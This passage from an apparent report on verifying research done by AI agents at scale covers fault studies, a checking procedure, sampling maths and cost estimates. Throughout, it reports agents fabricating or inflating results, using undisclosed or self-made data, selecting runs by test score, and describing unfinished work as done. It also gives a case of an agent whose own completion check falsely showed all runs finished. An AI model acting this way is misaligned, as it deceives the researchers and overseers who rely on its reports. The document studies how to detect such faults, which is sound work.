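at the 95% level. In a large batch, however, the checker can average the gaps. Over 100 honest results like this one, the average gap should lie within about 0.12 points of zero, so an average of 1.1 would be strong evidence that the agent had picked its best runs. A full record of all the runs would show the same thing directly.

Capturing the environment takes almost no extra work. Agents usually run inside a container, so the operator can automatically save the exact image, the commands, the seeds and every output. The main drawback is the storage required. At 10 GB per experiment, 10,000 experiments would fill 100 TB, though images that share layers need less.

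Once an agent's session ends, a checker can't ask it about unclear details, and Raff rarely managed to reproduce a paper's results when its authors didn't answer his questions. A new session with the same model may give a plausible explanation, but it has no memory of the experiment. This matters less if the operator saved the instructions, the model version and the whole session, because these contain most of what shaped the work.

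### Faults found in agent-run research

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist-v2, two open-source systems that can carry out whole machine learning projects. They invented a classification task that the underlying models could not have seen in training, and secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a valid method could score only about 80% or 70%. In five of 20 runs, AI Scientist-v2 used a subset of the data or generated its own, and three of these runs reported 100%. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of 20 runs, and neither of the resulting papers disclosed it. Re-running code that generates its own easy data would reproduce the 100% score, but a checksum on the data files would expose the problem.

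Luo and colleagues also tested how the systems choose which experiment to report. They gave each system's selection step five candidates, then swapped the test scores so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. AI Scientist-v2 never chose that candidate before the swap, but chose it in 49% of trials afterwards. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%. Choosing by test score inflates the reported result, just as reporting the best of 20 seeds does.

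According to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, Shah told a research integrity conference in Vancouver that the agents had fabricated results when experiments went badly, and that detecting this took "a lot of sleuthing". Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, said the findings were worth taking seriously but that such systems come with warnings that people must supervise every stage.

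Reading the finished paper is a poor way to find these faults. Luo and colleagues tested a language model on four kinds of fault, using 200 projects for each. Half of each set was faulty, and the team had planted some of the faults. Given only the paper, the model classified 51% of projects correctly, about as well as guessing. Adding the logs and code raised this to 74%. With them, the model caught 78% of the faulty projects but also flagged 30% of the sound ones.

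In *MLReplicate*, Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues (2026) asked six research systems to write papers based on descriptions of eight outstanding ICML 2025 papers. The 48 attempts produced 45 manuscripts. Eight were too short to review, and automated reviewers accepted ten of the other 37. People then reviewed those ten, and 59% of their reviews reported fabricated or unsupported claims. This figure is a share of reviews, although the abstract can give the impression that it is a share of manuscripts. People did not review the other 35 manuscripts.

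The human reviewers did not re-run any experiments. One of the six systems, CycleResearcher, writes papers without running experiments, so any new experimental result in its papers is fabricated. Reviewers reported fabricated or unsupported claims in only 33% of their reviews of its papers, the lowest share for any system with accepted papers. Some of its papers may have contained few results, but the low share is another sign that reviewers cannot tell from the text whether an experiment took place.

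These systems used models such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, which were old by late 2026. Lee and colleagues tested much newer ones. Scientists, nearly all from US national laboratories, proposed unpublished directions for follow-up work and set the conditions a good paper would have to meet. A language model then judged each submission, which failed if it breached any integrity condition.

| Fault | Submissions, out of 135 |
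|---|---|
| The paper and the code disagree | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the records | 85 |
| The paper describes work that the agent did not complete | 68 |
| The agent used held-out data during development | 23 |
| Comparisons or conclusions are misleading | 21 |
| Baseline results are wrong | 15 |
| Hard-coded results appear as if computed | 2 |

Results varied widely by agent. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4, while the other six agents passed on none.

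The number of failures also depends on the judge. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, re-graded 30 of the submissions with a different model and software setup. Their judge passed 12 and the original judge passed six, and the two disagreed on eight. The 114 failures are therefore good evidence that such faults are common, but a weak estimate of how many papers a different reviewer would reject.

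Most of the wrong numbers came from the agent's own files but were reported as something else. Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand and found 53 results without proper support, of which 47 were mix-ups of this kind. For example, one agent reported a standard deviation as an average error, and another reported one seed's result as the mean of three. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, the researchers estimated that such mix-ups made up 81% of the unsupported results.

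A program that only searches the files for each number would miss these errors. In the hand-checked sample, this kind of search accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter program with three steps:

1. It finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the reported number.
2. It scores how many words the sentence or table cell around the number shares with the entry's label and file name.
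3. It repeats the search with slightly altered numbers, such as 0.4573 in place of 0.4583, and certifies the real number only if its score is high enough and beats all the altered ones.

One paper reported the entropy of half a chain of quantum bits as 0.8749, and the program certified it because a result file contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". Another paper reported an accuracy-like result of 0.1000. That value occurred 24 times in the files, but the best match was a training setting, so the program did not certify it.

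People agreed with 78 of the program's 85 certifications (92%). But it certifies only about a quarter of results, and most of the others are also correct. A person checking results can use it to clear some numbers with little effort, and should treat the rest as unchecked.

Agents can also catch one another's mistakes. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports five cases in which helper agents invented or misrepresented results. Each time, a coordinating agent instructed to double-check their work found the problem before the final draft.

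### Which existing practices still work

| Practice | Carries over | Becomes cheap | Breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release rule | Checkers still need code, data and logs | A program can refuse an incomplete submission within minutes | A complete set of files can still describe work that never happened |
| Container | The saved image fixes the software | The operator can save an image after every run | Made-up data inside the image reproduces perfectly |
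| Badge | Separate labels for files that exist, code that runs and results that match | A program can update the labels after each new run | One badge per paper is too coarse for thousands of single results |
| Committee | Faults get repaired before publication | The agent can repair its code without waiting for a volunteer | Nobody has eight hours for each result |
| Challenge | Participants earn rewards for finding faults | Many agents can test the same result | Participants who choose their own targets favour easy ones |

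Release rules are easier to enforce within one organisation, because it owns the code and sharing it internally doesn't expose trade secrets. Privacy limits still apply, and objections about ownership and trade secrets return when the organisation wants to publish.

Committees and challenges need the largest changes. At most conferences, authors list the claims that evaluators will test, which would let an agent leave out its weakest results. Instead, once the agent has submitted everything, a program should draw the results to check. An open challenge is still a useful addition because outsiders may think of tests that the procedure doesn't include.

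### A procedure for 10,000 experiments

The plan below is for 10,000 experiments with one target result each. It assumes that 9,000 can each be re-run with a few fresh seeds within 30 minutes, that the other 1,000 need an average of 20 GPU-hours each, and that other work will build on 100 of those 1,000 results.

1. **Refuse whatever doesn't run.** A program starts the saved image on a clean machine without internet access, verifies the checksums of the data and runs a short version of the experiment. It also refuses submissions without logs or without a plan dated before the first run. The agent gets the error message and can try again.
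2. **Compare the records with the plan.** A program traces the reported numbers to result files and checks that every planned run took place.
3. **Re-run every cheap result**, with the recorded seed and with fresh ones. An agent also reads the code and compares it with the description of the experiment.
4. **Sample the costly results.** Re-run all 100 that other work depends on and a random 200 of the remaining 900. The other 700 get only a short test and a check of their records, or a re-run of part of the training if the agent saved checkpoints.
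5. **Send each mismatch to a second checker**, preferably of a different kind, that doesn't see the verdict of the first.
6. **Send the case to a person** if the two checkers disagree.

The refusal rule addresses a common failure. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, 128 of 135 submissions had inadequate files or records, even though the instructions listed what to provide. The researchers relaunched agents up to five times to let them finish, but the agents themselves judged whether their work was complete.

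Completed runs have to be checked against the original plan. In one of those tests, an agent planned to evaluate four kinds of mathematical function at two sizes, but scheduled them at only one. It then built its completion check from the schedule, so the check reported that 41 of 41 runs had finished, although four planned runs had never started.

Because the plan checks a larger share of the important results, any estimate of the overall fault rate has to correct for this. Suppose ten of the 100 important results and four of the 200 others are faulty. Each of the 200 stands for 4.5 results, so the estimate is 10 + 4 × 4.5 = 28 faults in 1,000, or 2.8%. Without this correction, the estimate would be 14 of 300, or 4.7%.

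### Sampling error and false alarms

A random sample can set an upper limit on the fault rate of a whole batch. If 1% of a large batch were faulty, the chance that 300 randomly drawn results contained no fault would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%.

If a perfect checker examines 300 random results and finds no fault, the fault rate is below about 1% at 95% confidence. That still allows for up to about 100 faulty results among 10,000. The limit rises to about 1.2% if the checker catches only 80% of faults, and to about 1.6% if a perfect checker finds one fault. The limit applies only to that batch, so the organisation needs a new sample after changing the model or instructions.

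False alarms are a bigger problem when an imperfect checker examines everything. If 10% of the 10,000 experiments are faulty, and the checker catches 80% of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones, it raises 800 correct flags and 900 false ones. The table compares this result with the one implied by the error rates that Luo and colleagues measured for their language model, again assuming that 10% of experiments are faulty.

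| Checker | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed rates | 800 | 900 | 47% |
| Language model with paper, logs and code | 783 | 2,700 | 22% |
| Language model with the paper alone | 470 | 3,987 | 11% |

The measured rates come from an older model that only read the materials, so a checker that also re-runs the experiments should do better. But the assumed false alarm rate of 10% may still be too low.

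The share of flags that are correct also depends on how many experiments are faulty. With the assumed rates and a fault rate of 1%, only 80 of 1,070 flags would be correct. If 84% of the experiments were faulty, as in the tests by Lee and colleagues, 6,720 of 6,880 flags would be correct. In that case, the organisation should fix or replace the agent instead of checking single results.

A second checker sorts the flags further. If it has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, the 1,700 flags divide as follows:

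| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second checker also flags it | 640 | 90 | 730 |
| Second checker disagrees | 160 | 810 | 970 |

People review the 970 disagreements. The 730 results with two flags go back to the agent for repair, which wastes some computing time on the 90 sound ones but doesn't damage any author's reputation. Another 200 faulty results, 2.4% of the 8,300 that the first checker accepted, pass unflagged. A random sample of 300 accepted results would contain about seven of them, enough to show the organisation that the checker is missing faults.

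Two language models may make the same mistakes, so it is optimistic to assume that their errors are independent. Combining a program with a language model is safer. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that when the tracing program and a language model both accepted a number, they were right in 51 of 52 cases.

The organisation can also estimate what share of faults its checkers catch by planting known faults in the batch. If they catch 80 of 100, their true detection rate for faults of that kind is probably between about 71% and 87%, though natural faults may be harder to spot. The organisation should limit how often an agent may resubmit a result and keep the checker's number secret, so that the agent can't adjust its code to match it.

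### Machine time and human hours

The best available data on machine time come from Dong and colleagues, whose STAI-X agents took a median of 40.1 minutes per paper (range 18 to 58). These times are from 30 repeat audits of the ten papers with known problems, not from the original check of all 36. Those ten papers had 39 results, or about four each.

If each experiment took as long to check as a whole paper, the first check of all 10,000 would take about 6,700 machine-hours, and a second check of the 1,700 flagged experiments would take another 1,100. A hundred machines working in parallel would finish in a little over three days. If checking time depends on the number of results instead, each check would take about ten minutes, and the total would fall to about 2,000 machine-hours.

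The STAI-X limit of 30 minutes per result is too short to re-run the costly experiments. Re-running the 300 sampled ones would take 6,000 GPU-hours, or $12,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. Re-running all 1,000 would cost $40,000.

The language model may cost more than the GPUs. The repeat audits averaged about 25 million tokens each, so 11,700 checks of that size would use about 290 billion tokens. At an assumed average price of $1 per million tokens, they would cost about $290,000. Ordinary programs should therefore do as much of the work as possible, including starting containers, comparing numbers and verifying checksums.

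The times per case in the next table are assumptions:

| Human work | Cases | Time per case | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settle disagreements between checkers | 970 | 30 minutes | 485 |
| Spot-check results that both checkers flagged | 100 | 30 minutes | 50 |
| Examine a random sample of accepted results | 300 | 1 hour | 300 |
| Total | | | 835 |

One person would need about 21 weeks. If both checkers had the error rates that Luo and colleagues measured with logs and code, people would have to settle about 2,060 disagreements, raising the total to about 1,380 hours. By comparison, giving each experiment the eight hours that SC25 budgeted per artifact would take 80,000 hours.

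Half an hour is enough to compare two conflicting runs, but understanding a whole project takes much longer. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a summary on AI as Normal Technology by some of Kirgis and Kapoor's team, reports that the researchers spent more than a hundred hours analysing the logs of two agent projects. At that pace, 835 hours would cover about 17 projects.

### What re-running can't reveal

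The main objection to re-running experiments is that it cannot reveal bad experimental design. Luo and colleagues asked two systems, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist-v2, to choose four of 20 test datasets. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice. AI Scientist-v2 drew 18% of its choices from the easiest group of datasets when given no earlier results, but 47% when the list included the best previous scores. A checker could reproduce every number from such experiments and still learn little about how well the method works on harder data.

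Reproducible work can still fail to answer the research question. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars for computing. One agent supplied a single script to reproduce all its results, but the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents had proposed some impressive ideas, then abandoned them after tests on poor or synthetic data. There were only two papers, and the original authors knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. But the larger study supports the same conclusion. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 papers, and none of the 135 papers from any agent met all the conditions that the scientists had set for success.

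The objection is correct, but the better response is to keep the re-runs and use people differently. Programs can find missing files, wrong numbers and undisclosed data without any knowledge of the field, which leaves experts more time to examine the design. Examining designs is also easier in large batches, because an agent often applies the same design to many experiments. If the 10,000 experiments came from 50 designs, an expert could spend eight hours on each design in 400 hours, on top of the 835. The best time for this review is before the agent starts, when a dataset or baseline can be changed without repeating any experiments. A flaw that the expert misses would affect about 200 results, so the most widely used designs deserve a second reader.

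People have to judge whether the data represent the problem, whether the comparison with the baseline was fair, and whether the result would support the claim even if every number were right. They also have to set the tolerances and decide which results matter enough to re-run however much compute that takes. A tolerance of one point may be harmless in an early search for ideas but far too loose for a result used to decide which large model to train.
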